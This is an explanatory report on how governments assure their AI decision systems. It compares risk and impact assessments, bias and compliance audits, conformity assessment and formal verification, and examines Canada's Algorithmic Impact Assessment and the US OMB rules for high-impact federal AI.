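# Assurance of public-sector AI: impact assessments, audits, conformity assessment and formal verification

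## The six assurance instruments and what each can show

Assurance of public-sector AI means measuring and evaluating the AI systems that governments use, and communicating the results so that others can judge whether to trust the systems. These systems screen benefit claims, rank job seekers, select tax returns for inspection and support many other official decisions. Some learned patterns from past cases through machine learning, and others apply rules that officials wrote.

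Officials, vendors and auditors check these systems in many ways and under many names. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations new to the subject, provides a convenient set of six instruments: risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audit, compliance audit, conformity assessment and formal verification. The guide presents these as a sample. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, lists the same six plus certification, performance testing and impact evaluation, which looks back at a system's effects after launch.

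### From accountancy to AI

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. Managers draw up a company's accounts, and investors who cannot inspect the books want someone else to confirm that the accounts are right. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes standards for accountants, extended the idea beyond historical financial information. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough good evidence to reach a conclusion about how well something meets stated criteria. The conclusion has to raise the confidence of intended users other than the party responsible for the thing being assessed. Under that definition, a ministry that tests its own model and files the result away has not provided assurance, even though it has learned something from the test.

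Accountants also grade their conclusions. For "reasonable assurance", the practitioner works until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low, then gives an opinion, such as "the model meets the criteria". For "limited assurance", the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error, as in "we saw nothing to suggest that the model does not meet the criteria". The UK guide has no such grading, so the reader of an AI audit must work out from its method how thorough it was.

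CDEI applied the accountants' model to AI. The model has five elements: three parties (the responsible party, the practitioner and the user of the result), an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. For a government system, the parties might be a benefits agency, an auditor and parliament. The criteria are usually the hard part. Company accounts have reporting rules to meet, but there is no settled definition of a "fair" fraud model. CDEI had already identified the lack of commonly accepted standards as the main barrier to checking AI against fixed requirements in an earlier post, *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021).

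### What each instrument asks and produces

| Instrument | Question | Main evidence | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, how likely is it and how bad would it be? | Staff workshops, questionnaires, system plans | Risk register or internal report |
| Impact assessment | How will the system affect people, their rights and society? | Questionnaire answers, design documents, consultation | Assessment report, sometimes public |
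| Bias audit | Do the inputs or outputs differ unfairly between groups? | Training data, outputs, data on group membership | Report with results for each group |
| Compliance audit | Has the organisation followed the rules? | Policies, records, case files, interviews | Report with findings against each rule |
| Conformity assessment | Does the product meet specified requirements? | Technical documents, tests, inspections | Declaration or certificate |
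| Formal verification | Does the program or model have this exact property for every input in a defined range? | The program or model, and a mathematical statement of the property | Proof or counterexample |

*AI assurance?* (2023), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that most versions of risk assessment and impact assessment share the same components. Assessors identify risks, rank them, plan how to reduce them, decide how to monitor them and communicate the findings. "Impact" usually includes good effects as well as bad, while "risk" combines the size of a possible harm with its likelihood.

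It matters more whose risks the assessment covers. In the UK guide's example, an online education company holds staff workshops, sends out questionnaires and has its internal auditors score the results, with reputation and revenue among the concerns. CDEI defined risk assessment even more narrowly, as a search for risks to the business that carries it out. An agency could fully meet that definition without considering how a wrong decision affects a claimant. Ranking risks also takes judgement, so it matters who does it. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a panel of patients, doctors and nurses for impact assessments in England's National Health Service, while other schemes leave the ranking to the project team.

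A bias audit can use one of two methods. The older one comes from research on discrimination, in which researchers send an employer two equally good CVs, one under a white British name and one under a South Asian name, and compare the replies. An auditor can test a model the same way by giving it matched inputs. The other method compares groups using existing data and outputs. In the UK guide's example, an auditor finds that a recruitment model favours applicants from a certain area, which may disadvantage people by ethnicity, age or disability because address can correlate with all three.

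A compliance audit uses rules that someone else has made. *ISSAI 400* (2019), published by INTOSAI, the international organisation of public auditors, defines it as an independent assessment of whether something complies with the "authorities" that serve as criteria, meaning laws and other binding rules. An auditor must be able to apply the rules. ForHumanity, a US non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, wants each criterion to be unambiguous and to allow only two answers, compliant or non-compliant. A rule such as "send a letter giving reasons within ten days" would meet this standard, unlike "treat claimants with respect".

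*Conformity assessment* (2020), the reference vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. The demonstration can include testing, inspection and certification. If it succeeds, somebody issues a statement of conformity, and repeated checks, which ISO calls surveillance, keep that statement valid. The EU's AI Act uses this approach, with harmonised standards supplying detailed requirements and notified bodies carrying out some of the assessments.

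Testing shows how a system behaves on the inputs tried, while formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. Someone must first state that property exactly. CDEI considered the method ineffective for anything ambiguous or subjective, and wrote that nobody can give formal guarantees that an AI system's outputs are fair. That holds for fairness in the ordinary sense. Formal verification can prove a narrower property, such as "changing the applicant's nationality alone never changes the result", but it cannot show whether that property is a good substitute for fairness.

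### Four ways to tell them apart

| Instrument | Judgement or criterion | Usual timing | Who usually does it | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Open-ended judgement | Before launch, with updates | First party | Product and the process around it |
| Impact assessment | Open-ended, often with set questions | Before launch, with updates | First party, sometimes with outsiders | Product in its setting |
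| Bias audit | Open-ended unless a rule fixes the measure | Before or after launch | First or third party | Product |
| Compliance audit | Fixed criterion | Mostly after launch | First, second or third party | Organisation or process |
| Conformity assessment | Fixed criterion | Before sale or use, then at intervals | First or third party | Mostly product |
| Formal verification | Fixed criterion | Before launch or after an update | First party or outside specialists | Product |

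CDEI drew the distinction between "risk assurance", which relies on open-ended judgement, and "compliance assurance", which tests against a fixed criterion. Open-ended assessment can find problems that no rule-writer foresaw, but two competent assessors may reach different conclusions. Testing against a fixed criterion gives comparable results but misses problems the criterion doesn't cover. CDEI classed bias audits as risk assurance, but they become mostly compliance assurance when a law prescribes the groups and the calculation.

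The available evidence depends on when the assessment takes place. Before launch, assessors can only make forecasts or test the system on old data, but the agency can still cancel the project cheaply. After launch, assessors can examine actual decisions, but only once people have received them.

The "party" labels describe the checker's relation to what is being checked. The first party is the organisation responsible for it, the second has an interest in it as a user or customer, and the third is independent of both. Under ISO's definitions, a consultant who works on behalf of an organisation and under its control still counts as first party, and a regulator that enforces consumer protection law can count as second party because it represents the users' interest.

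In government purchasing, which organisation is the first party depends on what is being assessed. The EU's AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. If a city buys a model from a software company and the model is being assessed, the company is the first party and the city, as customer, is the second. If the assessment covers how the city's staff use the model, the city is the first party. A city that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, and has no outside customer to question its work.

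How much independence matters is disputed, even within CDEI's own publications. In April 2021, CDEI held that independent third parties are essential for compliance assurance and optional for risk assurance. Its December roadmap warned more broadly that first- and second-party checks will often fail to justify trust, because the checker has a business interest in the result. The later position seems safer, particularly for bias audits, which are open-ended and can embarrass the organisation that pays for them. The UK guide's standard of independence is also loose. In its recruitment example, the third-party auditor also helps the developers fix the model. Accountants treat consulting as a separate service from assurance, and an auditor who returned a year later would be assessing their own work.

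An assurance check may examine an organisation, a process or a product, and what it can show depends on which of these it examines. ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023), published in December 2023, was the first international standard for AI management systems. It sets requirements for the policies, objectives and procedures by which an organisation governs its AI. ISO notes that it does not cover the details of specific applications, so a certificate is evidence about the organisation. A benefits agency could hold one and still run an inaccurate fraud model. The 2023 text remains the current edition. *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001* (BSI, 2026), from the British standards body, adopts that text for Europe and the UK without technical changes.

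Two companion standards followed in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May (ISO, 2025), gives guidance on impact assessment and recommends repeating the assessment from design through to monitoring after launch. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

### Where the labels overlap

In practice, the names of these instruments are used inconsistently. Canada's best-known instrument is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, but the Government of Canada describes it on its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page as a "mandatory risk assessment tool". The Ada Lovelace Institute found no common vocabulary across the field.

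"Audit" is the loosest of these terms. People use it for technical tests of a model's outputs, reviews of paperwork, inspections by regulators, broad studies of a system's social effects, and some risk and impact assessments. In ISO's stricter usage, the auditor must know the requirements before starting, so an open-ended bias audit does not qualify. An audit can also result in a conformity assessment. When a certification body audits an organisation's AI management system, the result is a third-party conformity assessment, as the scope of ISO/IEC 42006 (IEC, 2025) makes explicit.

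The UK guide is also inconsistent about conformity assessment. It first describes conformity assessment as a check on a product or system before it reaches the market, but later recommends it to organisations that want to demonstrate good internal governance. The guide's longer definition requires an independent assessor, which matches only ISO's definition of third-party assessment. ISO also lets providers assess and declare conformity themselves.

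Loose labels matter because some people gain from them. Audit washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look better checked than it is. In November 2022, Computer Weekly reported a warning from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, that badly designed audits are at best meaningless, and at worst distract from the harms they should reduce or even excuse them.

### One housing benefit model, six checks

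An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A city receives 50,000 claims a year for housing benefit, which helps tenants on low incomes with their rent, and its investigators have time to examine 2,000 of them. The city buys a model from a software company that scores each claim for the likelihood of error or fraud, and the investigators examine the 2,000 claims with the highest scores. The software company is the provider and the city is the deployer.

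Before signing the contract, city staff hold a risk assessment workshop. An investigator points out that the screen shows a score but no reasons, so colleagues under time pressure will probably defer to the score. The group rates this risk as likely and serious. They cannot learn from the workshop how often the model flags honest claimants, because it has not yet scored any local claims.

For the impact assessment, the team talks to tenants and a debt adviser. They find that the city suspends payments during an investigation, and that a tenant without savings could fall behind on rent even if the investigator later clears the claim. This is a forecast, so it cannot show how many tenants actually fall into arrears. Measuring that would take an impact evaluation a year or two after launch. Impact evaluation is one of the three techniques in CDEI's list that the UK guide leaves out of its six.

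After a year, an auditor compares how often the model has flagged claims from different groups. It has flagged 800 of 10,000 claims from lone parents (8%) and 1,200 of 40,000 from everyone else (3%), which gives an impact ratio of 0.375 (the lower rate divided by the higher). The bias audit has found a large gap in flagging rates, but it can't establish whether lone parents' claims contain more errors. The city investigated only the flagged claims, so nobody knows how many errors are in the other 48,000, or which households' claims contain them. To find out, the auditor would need the city to investigate a random sample of claims as well.

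City policy requires an investigator to write down a reason, other than the score, before opening a case. A compliance auditor pulls 200 files and finds no reason in 45 of them. The auditor can report that breach with confidence. But a compliance audit against this policy would not show whether the model did better than random selection, even if all 200 files had been in order.

The conformity assessment took place before the company sold the product. One requirement was that the system keep a log of every score for six months, but the assessor found that the software overwrote its logs after 30 days. The company fixed this and received its certificate. The assessor could not have known that the city would later feed the model data from a new claim form, on which several answers mean something different.

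Formal verification comes last, when the company updates the model. Specialists specify one property, that two claims differing only in the nationality field receive the same score. Their software searches the whole range of permitted inputs and finds a counterexample, a pair of otherwise identical claims with scores of 61 and 74. Ordinary testing might have missed it for years. Suppose the company then removes the nationality field and the software proves the property. The proof covers only the direct effect of that field. The model may still use postcode, and if people of one nationality cluster in a few districts, much of the old difference can survive.

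The city cannot judge the model as a whole from any one of the six instruments, and several depend on each other. The bias auditor's 8% figure is more informative when read with the debt adviser's account of how an investigation affects a tenant. The UK government likewise recommends combining techniques, with fewer for low-risk uses and more for high-risk ones.

### Why government is different

Much of the British writing on AI assurance is framed around markets. The UK government says that companies that assure their systems win customers' trust, protect their reputations and gain an edge over competitors. But if the city's model is bad, a housing benefit claimant cannot take the claim to another city with a better one, and the city loses no revenue by treating claimants poorly. This mostly removes the commercial pressure that might push a company towards honest testing, so the pressure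 has to come from law, politics or the courts.

Public decisions also need a legal basis, and people can challenge them. A company may often reject a customer because a model gave a low score, but an agency that stops a payment has to show that it had the power to do so and used it properly, which accuracy alone does not prove. Dutch officials learned this from SyRI, a system for detecting fraud. The INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* recounts that a district court in The Hague agreed with several non-governmental organisations that SyRI breached provisions of European law. A claimant who contests a decision also needs to know that a model played a part and what it relied on. Even a thorough internal risk register does not help if the claimant cannot see it.

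AI auditing in the private market is a young trade with unsettled standards. Government has one advantage, because most countries already have a supreme audit institution, an independent public auditor such as a court of audit or auditor general, with long experience of compliance audits. Such a body comes close to being a third party in ISO's terms, because it neither supplies nor buys the ministry's systems and the ministry does not choose it.

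These institutions have begun to adapt their methods. The Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, which the German federal audit office wrote with its counterparts in Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, includes a catalogue for auditors who examine machine learning in public administration. Early on, the UK's National Audit Office wrote in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not coming across many machine learning models in public decision-making, though it expected more. By March 2026, the presidency of EUROSAI, the European organisation of public auditors, described authorities across Europe as moving from pilot projects to full-scale use in *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026).

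The Netherlands Court of Audit's 2021 framework applies to simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning, according to the INTOSAI Journal's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. That is a sensible choice for a public auditor, since a claimant whose payment stops because of a hand-written rule needs a lawful decision and a working appeal as much as one whose payment stops because of a machine-learning model.

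## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), before they automate decisions about people or businesses. The questions cover the system's likely effects on people and the risks in the project itself. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines how much checking the department must do.

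The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an AIA. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for these departments, and the Secretariat is its staff. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials started drafting the directive in October 2017 and launched it in March 2019. New systems have had to comply since April 2020. Because the directive is an internal government rule rather than an Act of Parliament, the Treasury Board is responsible for dealing with departments that ignore it.

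### Which systems need an assessment

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists five conditions a system must meet for the directive to apply. A federal department must use the system. The department must have developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or significantly modified it since. The system must make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It must replace or assist human judgement. It must also be in production, which includes a small pilot if the results contribute to decisions about real clients.

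"Support" has a broad meaning here. A system that gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of a client's file is covered even if the officer makes the final decision. A model that estimates the probability of fraud is also covered, whether it uses machine learning or rules that officials wrote. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the directive to internal services such as hiring and security screening, so a tool that filters CVs for government jobs now needs an assessment.

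The directive does not cover spam filters, chatbots that point clients to government websites, or calculations from published formulas. It also excludes systems that apply a clear legal rule with no room for judgement, such as a minimum age of 18. This last exclusion rests on the assumption that programmers have turned the law into code correctly. A mistake in the age rule's code could deny an eligible person a benefit, and the department would have had no duty to complete an AIA.

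The directive covers about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority, is exempt under its own statute. The directive also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces and national security systems, although the government encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as security allows.

### How the answers become a score

The current version of the questionnaire has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The Government of Canada gives these maximum scores on the tool's official page, dated May 2026:

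| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What it covers, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, vulnerability of clients |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, developer, accountability |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs or changes with use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Type of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, income, reversibility |
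| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Who gave advice and when |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, appeals, privacy |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

The raw impact score measures the risks of automation, and the mitigation score measures how well the department manages them. If the department earns less than 80% of the available mitigation points, its final score equals the raw impact score. If it earns 80% or more, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75% and Level IV (very high) from 76% upwards.

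Suppose a department plans a model that recommends whether to approve disability benefits. The department's answers to the risk questions add up to 93 of a possible 169 points, or 55%, which puts the model at Level III. The department also earns 64 of the 77 mitigation points, or 83%, and so qualifies for a 15% deduction from its risk score. That lowers the score to about 79 points, or 47% of the maximum, and moves the model to Level II.

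With 61 mitigation points (79%), the same model would have stayed at 55% and Level III, one point short of the full deduction. The deduction can move any system with a raw score between 51% and about 59% from Level III to Level II, and any between 76% and about 88% from Level IV to Level III. Departments with systems near these boundaries have a strong reason to look for one or two extra mitigation points.

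A department could score nothing for consultation and still reach 87% of the mitigation points, comfortably enough for the deduction, because consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points. On the risk side, data carries slightly more weight than impact on people. A system with the maximum score in both the impact and decision areas would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need points from other areas to get beyond Level II. A real system with such severe effects would probably pick up many of those points, because it would use sensitive data or serve vulnerable clients. The final percentage is still a poor guide to how much harm a wrong decision could do, so the answers in the impact area are worth reading separately.

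The government tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because it denies credit for a safeguard that may not exist. For risk questions it has the opposite effect, because a team that does not know whether its system could harm a particular group gets a lower risk score than a team that knows it could.

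Departments complete the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that their answers match the system they built. They must publish the final results in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. After launch, they must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### What each level requires

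The 2023 text of the directive attached these duties to the four levels:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Reasons to each client who is refused or faces regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
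| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must make the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check on completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department. From Level II upwards, departments must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how a project may affect people differently according to gender and other characteristics. Duties at every level include testing for bias before launch, monitoring results, consulting the department's lawyers and telling clients how to challenge a decision.

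Under this text, the drop to Level II would let the department use the disability model to decide claims without an officer, and the deputy head would no longer have to approve the model. Peer review would still involve at least one expert. The 15% deduction can therefore let a department remove the human decision-maker because it has reported good safeguards elsewhere. That may be reasonable if appeals work quickly and the data is sound, but a good privacy plan does not make up for the loss of an officer who could spot a wrong refusal.

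### The amendments of June 2025

The Treasury Board reviews the directive every two years. One goal of the fourth review, which led to amendments on 24 June 2025, was to "increase and verify" compliance (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024). The Secretariat proposed that the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme approve each AIA before publication and send it a summary of how the system met the directive. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. These proposals suggest that the Secretariat had lacked a routine way to confirm that departments were following the rules.

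The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. Clients would receive notice even of Level I systems. The draft also removed an exemption for officers of Parliament such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. One change would have reduced openness by ending the duty to release government-owned source code. The Secretariat explained that it no longer required this of other government software.

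The government's brief summary of the adopted amendments lists more transparency about systems and their impacts, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and greater consistency with other policies. Some of the proposals appear on the current questionnaire page, which requires departments to approve updated assessments and covers how well a system performs for people with different personal characteristics. The questionnaire has also grown since an earlier version, which had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

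Departments had a year to make systems they had developed or bought before the amendments comply. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, from a Canadian digital services firm, gives the deadline as 24 June 2026. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (January 2026) recommended that departments' chief data officers take a lead role in governing AI. This may help with the AIA, since its questions about data carry the most points and project teams may not know the answers.

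### A published assessment of an unemployment benefit model

The employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have all completed AIAs, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). Published examples on the Open Government Portal include a mental health benefit for veterans and the proof-of-vaccination check in ArriveCAN, the government's app for travellers.

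Another AIA covers a machine-learning model for managing the workload of Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model run to 20 pages. The department expects the model to improve the service by letting officers give more attention to critical tasks. When asked how it will keep the system confined to the client needs it has identified, the department first answers that it must follow the directive, which involves a rigorous approval process. This is circular, because the AIA is part of the directive and is meant to find out what the department has done.

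The rest of the answer is more useful because it describes random manual checks, which agents carry out on claims for which the department anticipates no change in benefit. These checks let a department estimate how often a model wrongly sets a claim aside. The city in the invented housing benefit case had none.

The number of spot checks strongly affects the chance of finding errors. Suppose a model sets aside 10,000 claims and is wrong about 2% of them, or 200. An agent who checks 100 at random should find about two errors, but has a 13% chance of finding none. An agent who checks 500 should find about ten, and the chance of finding none is almost zero. If an AIA mentions spot checks without giving their number, readers have little basis for judging how reliably the checks would expose a bad model.

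### Peer review and the problem of self-scoring

The main objection to the AIA is that a department scores its own system. The department chooses the answers, gains from a lower impact level and may already have spent money on the project. US agencies face a similar conflict when they decide which of their own systems count as high-impact. Canada's main safeguards are publication and peer review.

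The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) sets out how the review should work. The department looks for experts with technical knowledge, such as data science, and ethical knowledge, such as privacy or human-centred design. Reviewers should normally have at least five years of relevant work experience. They may come from another public body, a university, a civil society organisation or a private company. The department may instead use an advisory board that the Secretariat specifies. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, and the Secretariat advises against choosing people from the department itself or having two departments review each other's work.

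The department then gives the reviewers the AIA and supporting documents, which can include source code, bias tests, privacy assessments and records of consultation. The reviewers first compare the answers in the AIA with this evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new AIA, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. They then examine data quality, fairness, security, the model and the department's readiness to run it. The Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months.

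At Levels II and III, the reviewers produce one report that separates major from minor issues. Level IV requires at least two independent reports. The department prepares a response, and the assistant deputy minister considers it alongside the peer review before launch. The department must then publish the full report or, where security, privacy or intellectual property prevents this, a plain-language summary. A newer version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* still requires review and publication from Level II upwards.

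Peer review is a serious check on a department that scores a Level III system as Level II. A reviewer who sees that the project uses sensitive personal data, when the department answered otherwise in the AIA, can refuse to continue, and the department cannot launch the system without a published review. The reviewer has less power over other problems. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason, and the Secretariat only encourages it to publish its response. The reviewer also may not have access to the model and does not have to reproduce the department's test results, so a review of the paperwork may well miss errors in them.

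The department also chooses the reviewer and may pay them. The Secretariat treats payment as a possible conflict of interest, and recommends a fair, documented fee that goes to the reviewer's institution where possible. Such a fee reduces the reviewer's incentive to please the department but does not remove it. If the Secretariat picked reviewers from a standing list, they would be more independent, but finding one with the right expertise and security clearance might take longer.

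The largest gap is at Level I, which requires no peer review. If a department wrongly scores a Level II system as Level I, no peer reviewer will check the score. The 15% deduction for mitigation makes this easier. A system with a raw score of 49 points (29%) belongs at Level II, but a strong mitigation score reduces it to about 42 points (just under 25%), which puts it at Level I. The system then avoids peer review because of the department's claims about its own safeguards, which the review would have tested. A simple remedy would be to base the peer review requirement on the raw score.

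For Level I systems, publication is the main outside check. It works best for claims that outsiders can compare with what they already know. A lawyer for benefit claimants may notice that a department has described a decision as easily reversible when appeals take a year, but cannot tell from a questionnaire whether the department tested its training data for bias. The check also depends on somebody reading the assessment, and people affected by a system may not know that it exists.

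### The federal AI register

The government published its first AI register in November 2025, partly to make its systems easier to find. The register covers far more than the decision systems that need an AIA. It lists 409 systems from 42 institutions, ranging from early projects to fully operational tools. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all of them in *Bureaucratic Silences* and found that institutions use 86% internally, to make their own work more efficient.

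This helps to explain why many registered systems may not need an AIA. A tool that sorts staff emails by keyword does not make or support an administrative decision, and a research project that affects no real clients is not in production. But the 86% figure is not an estimate of how many systems are exempt, because the directive covers some internal systems, such as a program that only staff use to summarise benefit applications, or software that screens applicants for government jobs. Finding out how many of the 409 systems need an AIA would require checking each one against the five conditions.

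Das and colleagues also examined what the entries leave out. They classified the descriptions using a framework that covers human discretion, bureaucratic processes and algorithmic decision-making. One researcher did the first round of coding, and the four authors then resolved disagreements through discussion. They did not calculate a score for how consistently separate coders would classify the same text. They concluded that the register obscures the discretion staff exercise, the training they need and the way they manage uncertainty. In their view, the register offers "visibility without contestability" because it presents AI more as a reliable tool than as part of a decision that somebody could contest.

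Their evidence concerns the register's entries, not the systems behind them. A department may train its staff well and have a good appeals process without mentioning either in the register. Some of the gaps probably arose because officials assembled the register from existing material, including AIAs, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and descriptions of the personal data that departments hold. They called it a minimum viable product, an early version with basic features for gathering feedback.

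The register's gaps still matter to someone who has lost a benefit. The fields Das and colleagues list include a system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results, but not its impact level or a way to appeal. The AIA includes questions about appeals, human involvement and the effects of a decision, so a published assessment can provide much of this missing information. If each register entry stated whether the system needs an AIA and linked to it, readers could spot systems that should have one but don't.

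## Risk rules for high-impact AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies must apply a fixed set of safeguards to any AI system that counts as "high-impact", and may skip them for the rest. The United States uses this single threshold, whereas Canada sorts automated decision systems into four levels. The threshold comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. OMB gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put the safeguards in place or stop using their high-impact systems.

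The memorandum replaced M-24-10, a Biden administration memo of March 2024 that required similar safeguards for AI affecting people's rights or safety. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, from the think tank Brookings, emphasised how little had changed.

### What counts as high-impact

A system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in any of six areas. These include civil rights, privacy, health, critical infrastructure, and access to jobs, housing, credit or government services.

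OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. They include benefit eligibility, fraud detection in government services, the hiring and firing of federal staff, medical diagnosis, police use of face recognition and risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country. An agency can overturn the presumption for a particular system, but an official has to give the reasons in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency has to publish a summary. OMB can ask for the full explanation.

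The rules do not apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact safeguards. OMB's definition of AI also excludes software that follows only human-written rules. A hand-coded formula that flags benefit claims for fraud would therefore fall outside the US rules, although Canada's directive would cover it.

### The seven safeguards

| Practice | What the agency must do | Leeway |
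|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Run tests that reflect expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce risks | Without access to the code, model or data, the agency may query the system or send the vendor test data |
| Impact assessment | Complete one before launch and update it | The agency decides how often to update it |
| Monitoring | Look for poor performance, security problems and unlawful effects | Testing and human review "where feasible" |
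| Training | Train and assess the staff who operate the system | The agency sets the frequency |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and a fail-safe against serious harm | Fail-safe "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate"; an existing appeals process may serve |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and take account of what they say | "Where appropriate" |

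The impact assessment has the most detailed requirements. The agency must describe the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and the schedule for reassessing it. A reviewer who did not help develop the system then looks for gaps, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. OMB requires this reviewer to come from within the agency, which makes the review a first-party check in ISO's terms. Canadian departments can use outside reviewers and must publish the assessment, whereas US agencies must document theirs but do not have to publish it.

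OMB sets no pass mark for any of the seven practices, such as a maximum error rate or an acceptable gap between groups. It leaves officials to judge whether a system performs "at an appropriate level". An auditor can therefore confirm that an agency completed all seven without learning whether the system works well.

### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

Only the chief AI officer may waive a safeguard, and the officer cannot delegate that power. The officer must show, through a risk assessment of the particular system, that the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

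Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the safeguards "where practicable" and let people opt out where possible. If a high-impact system outside a pilot lacks a required safeguard and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using it.

### What happened on 3 April 2026

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters from the federal technology news site asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The article describes the position of 15:

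| Position in April 2026 | Number | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Told FedScoop they had complied | 3 | Labor, NASA, Veterans Affairs |
| Reclassified systems as not high-impact | 2 | Energy, Environmental Protection Agency |
| Had met only some requirements | 1 | State |
| Published an inventory without risk levels | 1 | General Services Administration |
| Had identified no high-impact systems | At least 3 | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
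| Neither replied nor published an update | At least 5 | Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation |

Even the top row should be read with some caution, because NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that monitoring was still under development and the independent review was incomplete. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or returned them to a pre-deployment stage.

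The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. This may well have been right, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The Environmental Protection Agency also removed the label from a records management system, but the agency's one remaining deployed high-impact system did not meet all the requirements.

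FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the tool didn't need a waiver because the department had classified it as not high-impact. Agencies probably use waivers so rarely because reclassifying a system is easier. They must renew a waiver every year and report it to OMB, while a decision that a system is not high-impact doesn't expire and removes all seven obligations.

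### What makes an output a "principal basis"

In a memo to department heads on 27 August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI is generally not high-impact when agencies use it to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or analyse hiring data (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). Yet OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening.

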